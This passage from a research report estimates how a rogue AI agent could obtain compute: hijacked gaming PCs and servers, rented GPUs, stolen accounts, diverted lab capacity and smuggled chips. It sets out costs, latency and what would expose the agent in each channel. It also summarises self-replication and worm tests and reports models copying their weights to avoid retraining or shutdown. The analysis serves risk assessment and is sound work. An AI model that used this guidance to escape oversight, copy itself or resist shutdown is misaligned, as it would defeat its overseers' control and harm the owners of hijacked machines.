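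Home connections are far slower, and an upload speed of 2.5 MB a second carries only about 76 tokens a second. The weights alone would fill 417 gaming cards with 24 GB each, and each card would run at well under 1% of its capacity. To match the 15,000 tokens a second of the 160 H100s, an agent would need nearly 200 such groups, or about 82,000 cards, which is over 500 gaming PCs for each H100.

Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, makes this worse. A model can't start on the next token of a text until it has finished the last one, and each token has to pass through every card in turn. If each hop between homes takes 30 milliseconds, the delay grows with the number of cards:

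| Model | Weights | 24 GB cards needed | Network delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1 | None |
| 122 billion at 4 bits | 61 GB | 3 | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 500 GB | 21 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 trillion at 8 bits | 10 TB | 417 | 12.5 seconds |

With the largest model, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take nearly three and a half hours. The group of 417 cards can still generate 76 tokens a second in total, but only by working on about 950 texts at once, and each text needs memory that the weights have already filled. Fibre connections don't solve this, because a home that can upload 125 MB a second could reach 3,800 tokens a second only if the agent had almost 48,000 texts in progress.

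An agent could reduce the delay by choosing homes in the same city, or by having a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large one to check in a single pass. Together these might make generation several times faster. But an answer that would have taken three hours would still take most of an hour, and agents often write thousands of tokens before they act. Reading is also slow, since a 100,000-token document would take 22 minutes to pass through a 2.5 MB/s connection.

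The agent also has to deal with PCs dropping out. If each PC has a 99% chance of staying on and connected for the next hour, which is generous for a household, the chance that all 417 do so is 1.5%. At 99.9% per PC, it is 66%. When a PC drops out, the agent has to load its part of the model onto another machine and redo the lost work for every text in progress. Keeping two PCs for each part reduces the hourly chance of an interruption to about 4% in the 99% case, but doubles the number of machines to 834.

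Measured results agree with the table for mid-sized models. In 2022, Petals, a system for pooling volunteers' GPUs over the internet, ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on consumer cards at about one token per second. Petals had willing volunteers, whereas a rogue AI would have to hide its use of hijacked PCs, but software has improved since then. A pool of hijacked PCs could therefore probably run a model of a few hundred billion parameters slowly. It would be close to useless for running a 10-trillion-parameter model on anything urgent.

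### What renting costs

On 16 October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour at neoclouds, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was higher, at $3.53, but it came from 36 listings and wasn't weighted by how much each seller rents out. Older GPUs are cheaper. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an A100 at $1.35 an hour and an H100 at $2.73 on Massed Compute, a rental marketplace. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 cost far more, at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

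An agent with a 27-billion-parameter model could therefore run continuously on a rented A100 for about $985 a month. Running the 10-trillion-parameter model on 160 H100s would cost $438 an hour, or $3.8 million a year, and would let the agent run about 300 copies at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. The small agent could plausibly cover its costs through freelance programming or petty fraud, but the large one would need the income of a successful company or a major ransomware gang.

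Gaming cards are also for rent, often from private owners who list their PCs on a marketplace. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the RTX 4090 (24 GB) from 6 cents an hour and the RTX 5090 from 14 cents. These are the lowest listings and can't be typical, since the same page listed an H100 at 16 cents. The owner's costs give a better guess. A $2,500 card spread over three years comes to 9.5 cents an hour, and electricity adds about 9 cents, so the normal price is probably 20 cents or more.

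This limits what a hijacked gaming PC is worth to an agent that can pay. Hijacking a PC that is on for eight hours a day saves the agent about $48 a month compared with renting a similar one. Hijacking a server with eight H100s that runs all day saves it about $16,000 a month, as much as about 330 gaming PCs. The server can also run a trillion-parameter model without the delays of sending data between homes. On these figures, neoclouds, where Sutskever has called for better security, are a much more valuable target than household devices.

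Suppose hijacking a gaming PC, including the search for it, costs 10 cents per hour of use, and renting the same card costs 20 cents. By the formula *K*(1 − *c*/*m*), if the device channel is closed, the agent loses half of the compute it was getting from hijacked PCs, or all of it if no seller will rent to the agent.

A gaming PC is also harder to use in secret than a router. A card drawing 450 watts around the clock uses 10.8 kWh a day, which adds about $49 to a monthly electricity bill at 15 cents per kWh. It also heats the room. The owner of a hijacked camera might never notice, but a PC owner will probably notice slow games and fans that are loud all night. The agent could run the card only when nobody is using the PC, or at half power, but it would then get less compute from each machine and need more of them.

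### What buying costs

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's launch price in 2022 as $34,000. Spread over three years of constant use, this is $1.29 an hour, or about $1.40 with electricity. Buying therefore costs about half as much as renting at October's rate of $2.74 an hour, provided that the agent can wait around 17 months to break even and has somebody to install the chips. Those conditions are hard for an agent in hiding to meet, so it may prefer to rent and be able to leave at once.

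Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips intermediaries can move. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Many of the human buyers had local companies and friendly officials, which a rogue agent would lack. But the largest model needs only 160 H100s, less than 1/4,000 of the median estimate.

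### Where the world's AI chips are

An H100-equivalent is a measure of arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. The measure ignores memory and connections between chips, so it overstates the usefulness of chips that are fast but can't work together.

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. The total is certainly much larger now. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to roughly triple again, to about 60 million sold by the end of 2026. The chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according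 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including neoclouds, Chinese companies and AI developers, held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Four of the five large owners also rent out chips, so the rental channel is far larger than an agent needs to survive, but most of that capacity is already in use. In May 2026, Epoch AI described supply as tight, with hourly prices up about 30% that year. An agent could probably find eight H100s at short notice, but a seller would want to talk to someone before filling an order for ten thousand.

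The companies that use the chips are often not the ones that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
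| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably running. OpenAI's figure is based on the electrical capacity it disclosed, while the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on guesses about how their parent companies divide up their chips.

On these numbers, the facility channel looks very different from the others. An agent inside OpenAI that diverted a thousandth of the company's compute would have about 1,740 H100-equivalents, enough for ten copies of the 160-GPU arrangement. Renting that much would cost $42 million a year. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest single site, at New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it calculates that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had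 overtaken New Carlisle by November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A 10-trillion-parameter model running on 160 H100s would use about 0.02% of New Carlisle's capacity, less than the share of machines that is normally broken or idle in a large cluster.

The device channel is smaller than these totals, but in theory it is not trivial. A good gaming card does roughly a third of an H100's 8-bit arithmetic, so 10 million of them would be worth about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, almost twice what OpenAI was using. No agent would get them all. If it hijacked 1% of them and each was on for a third of the day, it would have about 11,000 H100-equivalents running at any time. An agent with a 27-billion-parameter model could run tens of thousands of copies on these PCs, but an agent with the 10-trillion-parameter model would get less out of them than out of 100 rented H100s.

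### Running copies and training a better model

Copies of a small model hardly need to communicate. Each one runs on its own PC and sends back a few kilobytes of text, so slow connections and machines that drop out hinder the agent little. Training a better model on scattered machines is much harder, because training needs more memory and the machines must exchange more data.

Training a model requires storing its weights, the planned changes to them, and a running record of past changes. This usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for running the model. A 24 GB card that can run a model with 40 billion parameters can train one with only about 1.5 billion. Training the 27-billion-parameter model takes 432 GB, or six H100s, plus the memory needed to process the training text.

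The machines also have to exchange their updates to the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, ordinary training would have each machine send about 40 GB after every step, which takes over four hours at 2.5 MB a second. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect reduced this traffic about 400-fold by synchronising its machines only once every hundred steps and rounding the data they sent to one byte per parameter. It trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents, and kept them computing 83% of the time. This shows that an agent wouldn't need all its GPUs in one building. But each site was a server with eight H100s that could hold the whole model, so the method would help an agent with scattered rented or hijacked servers far more than one with hijacked PCs.

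The amount of arithmetic needed for training is a further obstacle. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take 347 million GPU-hours and cost about $950 million at October's rental price. All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could finish it in just over eight days, but a thousandth of that compute would take 23 years. The 100,000 hijacked gaming PCs would need about three and a half years, even with perfect connections and enough memory, and the model would be long out of date by then.

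Instead of training a model from scratch, an agent could improve the weights it already has by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the trainer strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. Scattered machines can make the attempts and send back only the results, while a central server updates the weights. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, this way with GPUs contributed by volunteers, though it ended up only slightly better than the model it started from. Hijacked PCs could therefore contribute to training for an agent with a few good servers and a small model. Hardening PCs would slow this training, but how much depends on the price of renting the same kind of GPUs.

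### The channels compared

October's rental price of $2.74 is close to the $2.50 in the invented example of the agent that needs volume. No single figure can replace the example's $1 for devices, because the cost depends on the model the agent runs. If each hijacked PC costs 10 cents an hour, an agent running a small model pays about 30 cents an hour for the equivalent of an H100, because three gaming cards can match one. With a 10-trillion-parameter model on ordinary home broadband, it pays more than $50. An agent with the small model therefore has a reason to hijack PCs even if it can rent, but an agent with the large model has no reason to unless every other channel is closed.

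A stolen cloud account gives the agent GPUs on which it can load its own weights. A stolen account with an AI service only lets it query the provider's models, so the agent can use the account to run itself only if it is based on one of those models. In that case, it could keep running without a copy of its weights.

In the table, "measured" means somebody observed the figure in a market or a test, and "estimated" covers published estimates and the arithmetic above. Nobody has published reliable figures for how long an AI agent could use each channel before someone noticed, so the last column lists what would probably expose the agent.

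| Channel | Cost to the agent per hour | Capacity | Largest model supported | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Unknown; renting a similar gaming card costs about $0.20 (estimated) | About 10 million suitable gaming PCs (estimated); share open to hijacking unknown | About 40 billion parameters on one card (estimated); 176 billion over the internet at one token a second (measured) | Unknown; noise, heat and electricity bills |
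| Server | Unknown; renting eight H100s costs about $22 (measured) | Unknown | About 1.1 trillion on one eight-H100 server (estimated) | Unknown; administrators and slow jobs |
| Rental | $2.74 per H100 (measured) | Millions of H100-equivalents in total (estimated); amount free at short notice unknown | 10 trillion on 160 H100s (estimated) | Unknown; customer checks and failed payments |
| Account | Unknown for an AI agent | Unknown | As for rental with a cloud account (estimated); only the provider's own models with an AI-service account | Unknown; the account holder's bill |
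| Facility | Nothing | 0.6–1.7 million H100-equivalents at each of five developers (estimated); share an agent could divert unknown | Any model the facility already runs | Unknown; the operator's monitoring |
| Purchase | About $1.40 per H100 over three years (estimated) | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (estimated) | 10 trillion on 160 H100s (estimated) | Unknown; sellers, landlords and power use |

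## Controlled tests of AI systems acquiring machines and copying themselves

In several tests in 2026, AI agents broke into computers and launched working copies of AI models on them without human help. In each test, the researchers chose beforehand which channel the agent would use to get compute. The results therefore give some idea of how well agents can use particular channels, but not of which one a rogue agent would choose.

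### Breaking into a GPU server

The test that covered the most steps comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Air and colleagues used a single prompt to tell each agent to break into a server, find login details there and set up a working copy of a model. The server ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take control of the machine, transfer the model's weights and the software that lets it act as an agent, and start both. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered requests.

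| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
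| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into a weak server and install another developer's model. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic.

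Claude had more trouble producing working copies than breaking into the server. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. Nearly all the progress in the nine months between the two models was in transferring files and installing software. An agent needs the same skills to set itself up on a rented GPU, so the improvement also makes rented compute easier to use. Developers have released considerably stronger models since March 2026, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

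The copies could also make further copies. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 19% of attempts on the first server succeeded. The resulting copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server, and the next generation in 6% of attempts on a third. With one attempt at each server, an agent would succeed on all three about once in a thousand tries, although a real agent could keep trying. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time.

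Air and colleagues had rented all four machines. At October's prices, that much time on three A100s and one H100 would cost less than $20. An agent with that much money and a willing seller could have rented the same GPUs without breaking into any machines.

The targets were also much easier to attack than real ones. They had no web application firewall, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts, and they stored login details where few real applications would. The prompt named the target, so the agent never had to search for one. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable, which they didn't test.

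They also point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, and an administrator would probably notice sooner if someone was using all the GPUs.

### Why this is evidence about servers

Every target in the Palisade test had a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory and ran a web application that the agent could reach directly. Most home PCs have neither, and home routers normally block connections from outside. An agent would have to get into a home PC some other way, for example by deceiving its owner, and the test did not measure how well it could do that.

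Home connections would also slow the copying down. The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, which would take 13 hours to send at 2.5 MB a second. In a minority of successful runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of sending them. This would help an agent on home connections, where downloads are usually faster than uploads, but only if its weights were public.

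The Palisade results are therefore evidence about the server channel. Patching each web application would have removed the flaw the agent used, but making every household device impossible to hijack would not have prevented any of these copies. However, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B could also run on a gaming card, so it would not always need such a server.

In October 2026 Anthropic published tests that bear more directly on household devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading on their own to devices such as smart TVs and ovens. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that researchers ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes in one experiment. Critics replied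 that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results did not show self-replication.

The TV boxes show that cheap devices can supply some compute if they work together. If each box could spare 1 GB of memory, 15 of them could hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. But if each box were in a different home, 30 milliseconds from the next, network delay alone would add nearly half a second to every token.

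The larger obstacle is that the models best able to copy themselves are too big for such devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) says that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and stronger models could complete the whole process in tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts an earlier version, GLM-4.7, at 358 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is about as large, it needs around 180 GB even at 4 bits per parameter.

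Anthropic's warning is therefore a forecast that small models will soon catch up. That is plausible given how fast they have improved, and it would make household devices more useful to an agent.

### Small devices as stepping stones

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different use for small devices. It describes a test of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built around an open-weight model that fits on one 80 GB GPU. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines. These included servers, workstations and internet-connected devices such as cameras, and only five represented GPU servers. Unlike Palisade's agents, the worm started with no information about which machines were on the network or what vulnerabilities they had.

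On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and installed copies of itself on 20. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, but when one copy failed, others tried the same machine again. It needed about five days to reach half the network, which is slow compared with older worms.

A copy on a camera couldn't run the model there, so it sent its queries to a machine with a GPU and used the camera to attack other machines. Copies also shared the passwords they found, some of which opened other machines. Small devices here are a way to reach servers rather than a substitute for them, so hardening a company's cameras could protect its GPU servers. A home camera is less likely to share a network with a GPU server, though it might share one with a gaming PC.

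Hardening against such a worm would also require faster patching. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Once Guan and colleagues gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, 41 of its 67 attempts succeeded. Patching a single flaw, which can stop a conventional worm, may not stop this one because it can look for another.

The test did not show the whole cycle at once. During the seven-day runs, the model ran on GPUs that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, they gave the worm full access to a GPU machine, and it set up its own model there in 22 of 32 attempts. Every machine on the network had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine, and nobody was defending them.

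Guan and colleagues also did not let their worm use any keys for cloud or AI services, though a worm can find such keys on the machines it takes over. They wanted to show that it could survive without relying on a company that might cut it off, and they note that a future worm could use such keys to expand. The test therefore can't show whether the worm would have stopped hijacking servers once it had a cloud account.

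### Paying for compute

Of the tests in this section, only RepliBench's involve buying compute. Black and colleagues published the benchmark, which has 20 groups of tasks, in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, copying a model onto that compute, and keeping access to it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include passing know-your-customer checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. The Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and RepliBench is its own benchmark.

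The benchmark tests each step separately, so a model that fails to obtain compute can still attempt the later tasks. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A 7% success rate per attempt is enough to reach that mark. Such a rate is good enough for an agent that can try ten cloud companies in turn without being noticed, but not for one whose first failed identity check alerts the other companies.

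The UK AI Security Institute tracked progress on 11 of the groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access. On this evidence, the first steps of the rental channel were easier for agents in 2025 than the later ones. Claude's improvement in the Palisade test suggests that copying has since become much easier too.

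A real agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would get through all four 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than what an agent would face, and the Institute warns that a model might pass them and still fail in a real setting. In a test, no bank can follow up an identity check by asking for a video call or freezing the account a week later. RepliBench is therefore weak evidence that a rogue agent could rent GPUs, but there is no comparable evidence on how a real seller's checks would affect its chances.

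### Machines the agent can already use

Other tests don't require the AI system to acquire a machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave 32 AI systems access to a target machine and asked each one ten times to copy itself there. A copy counted only if it ran independently of the original and could do everything the original could. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

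Pan and colleagues stress that the smallest successful models can run on personal computers. But the target in their tests was a software container on a server, so the finding is about what the models can do once they have a suitable machine. It applies equally whether the agent rented, stole or hijacked that machine, and hardening devices would affect only hijacking.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because Pan and colleagues' results and RepliBench's pointed in opposite directions. They considered only studies they had found by August 2025, which excludes the Palisade test. The RepliBench and Pan results don't necessarily conflict, since Pan and colleagues gave their agents access and RepliBench also tested whether agents could obtain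 resources. Models could have been good at copying themselves onto a machine they could already access and poor at some of the other steps.

The closest test to the facility channel is from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu and colleagues put agents based on 21 models and model variants in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of machines that work together, and told them to keep it available. The service was the agents themselves. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the agents to free resources. Agents based on 18 of the 21 launched at least one new copy, but only seven found the lasting solution, which was to start a separate service that the process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs.

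Some agents used far more of the cluster than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash launched more than three copies in 80% of runs but found the lasting solution in only 20%. These agents didn't have to hack, pay or pass an identity check, because they already had permission to start copies. A limit on how many copies an agent may start would have prevented this, and only the cluster's operator could have set one. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the agents were following their instructions, so the test doesn't show that a rogue agent could hide in a facility whose operator was looking for it.

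### Capability and propensity

The prompt in the Palisade test told the agents to copy themselves or another model, so the test measured whether they could do it (capability) but not how likely they were to try without being told to (propensity). In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute said there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

Some models have tried to copy themselves in special circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, it copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Pan and colleagues also saw an agent copy itself without instructions, after it learned during another task that humans intended to shut it down. The researchers set up these situations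 to see whether the models would react, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

A low propensity makes a rogue agent less likely to appear, but it doesn't protect against an agent that a criminal has told to spread. Propensity could also influence how an agent gets machines. GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs of the Palisade test, which involved breaking into a server. A model that refuses to hack a server might still rent one, since renting is normally legal. If so, training models to refuse hacking would lead some rogue agents to rent servers instead, making device security less important. This is a guess, because no agent in these studies was offered both options.

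### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measured how much a GPU-hour costs an agent through each channel, including the time it spends searching and the machines it loses when someone detects it, and none covered buying chips through intermediaries. No agent had to keep control of a hijacked machine while a defender tried to force it out, and no frontier model copied its own weights.

Most importantly, no test let an agent choose between ways of getting compute. Researchers could give an agent a small budget and a simulated internet with badly secured PCs, GPU servers, a leaked cloud key and a cloud company that checks customers' identities. They could then secure the PCs and measure how much compute the agent lost. Hardening would have worked if the agent got stuck at the identity check, but if it rented more GPUs, that would support the objection that a rogue agent can get compute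 elsewhere.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly, since an agent that really spread across the internet would cause the harm they were worried about. A simulation avoids this danger, but the researchers would have to decide how strict the simulated cloud company was and how many simulated PCs were easy to hijack. The agent's choices would depend on those decisions, so the experiment could show how an agent responds when each source of compute is easier or harder to get, but not how hard each one is to get in the real world.

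## Criminal markets in stolen and fraudulently obtained compute

Criminals have been stealing compute for more than a decade, despite owners' efforts to keep them out. At first they used it mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and since 2024 they have also stolen access to AI models. They tend to move to whatever pays best, so their behaviour is some evidence of what each way of getting compute costs.

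### Mining on other people's machines

Mining is a calculation that helps maintain a cryptocurrency's records, and miners earn new coins for doing it. In cryptojacking, a thief mines on someone else's machine and keeps the coins, while the victim pays for the electricity or the cloud server. Most cryptojackers mine Monero, because ordinary processors can mine it and its payments are hard to trace.

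Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, made the largest academic estimate of earnings from crypto-mining malware up to that time. They searched about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 for the addresses that received the coins, then looked up how much those addresses had been paid by mining pools, which are groups of miners that share rewards. They found that 2,235 Monero campaigns had earned about $58 million. Ten of them earned $38 million of this, while 2,013 earned fewer than 100 coins each, or less than about $8,000 at the average price in the data. The total leaves out pools that don't publish their payments, and the dollar value depends on when the criminals sold.

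An ordinary PC earns a thief very little. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) reports that when a Windows PC mined through its web browser for 85 minutes, the thief gained $0.00064 and the owner lost $0.0045, seven times as much. At that rate, a PC mining around the clock would earn about a cent a day and take 50 years to produce one Monero coin. Slowing the miner makes it harder to notice, but it cut the thief's gain by 93% and the owner's loss by only 64%, so the owner lost 36 times what the thief gained. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) could trace only $15,000 to the browser miners it studied, though this is a lower bound.

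Hijacking far more devices doesn't necessarily give an agent much more usable compute. Bijmans (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, followed criminals who controlled up to 1.4 million routers over ten months, about 70% of those one manufacturer had in use. At the peak, they controlled 440,000 at once. The routers added mining code to the web pages that passed through them, and the PCs behind them did the mining for as long as a page stayed open. Bijmans based one set of revenue estimates on an average visit of six seconds. No agent could run a useful model in bursts that short, so even this hijacking would have given it almost no compute. The case does confirm that a single flaw can let attackers take over most of one manufacturer's devices.

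Servers do more work per machine, and no one is nearby to hear the fan speed up. One piece of mining malware had infected more than 3,400 servers by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. But cloud servers are an expensive way to mine. In 2022 the cloud-security company Sysdig estimated that one criminal group had earned $8,100 by mining on hijacked cloud machines, while costing the owners about $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar earned.

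This ratio helps estimate what stolen compute might cost a rogue agent. A thief who earns two cents by mining with a dollar's worth of cloud time would earn more by selling that time to anyone who offers three cents. If mining were the only other use for stolen cloud servers, an agent could buy time on them for a few per cent of the normal price.

### Cloud accounts that nobody pays for

Cloud companies offer free trials to attract customers and usually let them pay at the end of the month, and criminals exploit both practices. In a campaign that researchers named PurpleUrchin, one group opened free accounts in bulk and mined a little cryptocurrency on each. By January 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 130,000 accounts. At its busiest, the group was opening three to five accounts a minute on one service.

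The campaign got past sign-up checks on a huge scale but did not produce much compute. Free accounts normally come with a small share of an ordinary processor and no GPU. Sysdig estimated that each Monero coin the group mined, then worth about $150, would cost the providers more than $100,000. The group also left bills unpaid, but one that Palo Alto Networks singled out was for only $190, which would rent one H100 for less than three days at October 2026's price of $2.74 an hour.

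According to US prosecutors, Charles O. Parks III used false names and business affiliations to open accounts with two large cloud providers between January and August 2021. He persuaded them to give him more computing power and let him pay later, and he deflected their questions about unusual use and unpaid bills. He took more than $3.5 million of compute and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

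At October's price, $3.5 million would pay for about 220 H100s running continuously for those eight months, more than the 160 needed to run a model with 10 trillion parameters. The comparison is generous, because that price comes from neoclouds, which charge less than large cloud companies, and because sellers may be more careful now that GPUs are scarce. But Parks worked mostly by writing plausible messages to the providers' staff, which AI agents do well. His case is better evidence than PurpleUrchin that the account channel could support a large model, although it is a single case and the providers eventually cut him off.

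A newer kind of free-trial abuse targets AI services directly. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a general-purpose connection that other programs can use. Developers created 93% of them in 2026. The projects contained 1,588 routes to 64 services, and 19% of the routes could choose or switch between accounts, which lets a user with several accounts get more free use than one account allows. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could check, 58 explicitly banned at least one of these practices.

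These figures count software projects, some of which may have hardly any users. An agent can't run its own weights on a free AI account, but an agent running a small model on a gaming PC could use a free account to send its hardest problems to a much better model.

Hijacked household devices matter more to this kind of fraud than to mining. Criminals mostly sell the use of the devices' internet addresses, or hire the devices out in large numbers to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Trend Micro's *Router Roulette* reports that criminals rent hijacked routers to one another to hide where their traffic comes from, and most likely also supply them to companies that sell access to home connections. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that websites generally assume a visitor from a home connection is an ordinary person. Home addresses therefore help fraudulent sign-ups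 pass a cloud company's checks.

### Stolen access to AI services

Cloud companies also sell access to AI models and charge for each token. Since 2024, criminals have used stolen passwords and keys to use these models at other people's expense, a crime that security researchers call LLMjacking. Sysdig published the first documented cases in May 2024, and *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes how the crime has since grown into a commercial market.

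The best-known figure from those first cases, that one stolen account could cost its owner $46,000 a day, is a maximum that Sysdig calculated, not a bill that any victim received. It assumes that the thief uses the account's full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, all day, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. The maximum would be different for an account with other quotas or prices. In October 2026, $46,000 would rent about 700 H100s for a day, but the thief doesn't get GPUs to use as he likes.

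A provider's rate limits can stop a thief from reaching the maximum. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from May 2026 in which the security company CrowdStrike saw an intruder send nearly 200,000 requests through one hijacked account in two minutes. Many seemed to come from the intruder's own customers. The provider's rate limits then restricted further use. CrowdStrike gave no final bill, and multiplying those two minutes up to a full day would be wrong, because the limits are meant to prevent sustained use at that rate.

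Other widely quoted numbers come from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to see who attacks them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on decoys that imitated exposed AI systems. The sessions took place over 40 days and came from several groups, according to their longer account. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Another company, GreyNoise, logged over 91,000 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*.

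A session on a decoy is only an attempt, and one automated scanner can make thousands, so session totals don't measure how much compute was stolen. But they show that an agent looking for open AI servers would have plenty of competition. Cohen and Fogel found that attempts begin within hours after a server appears in public scan results.

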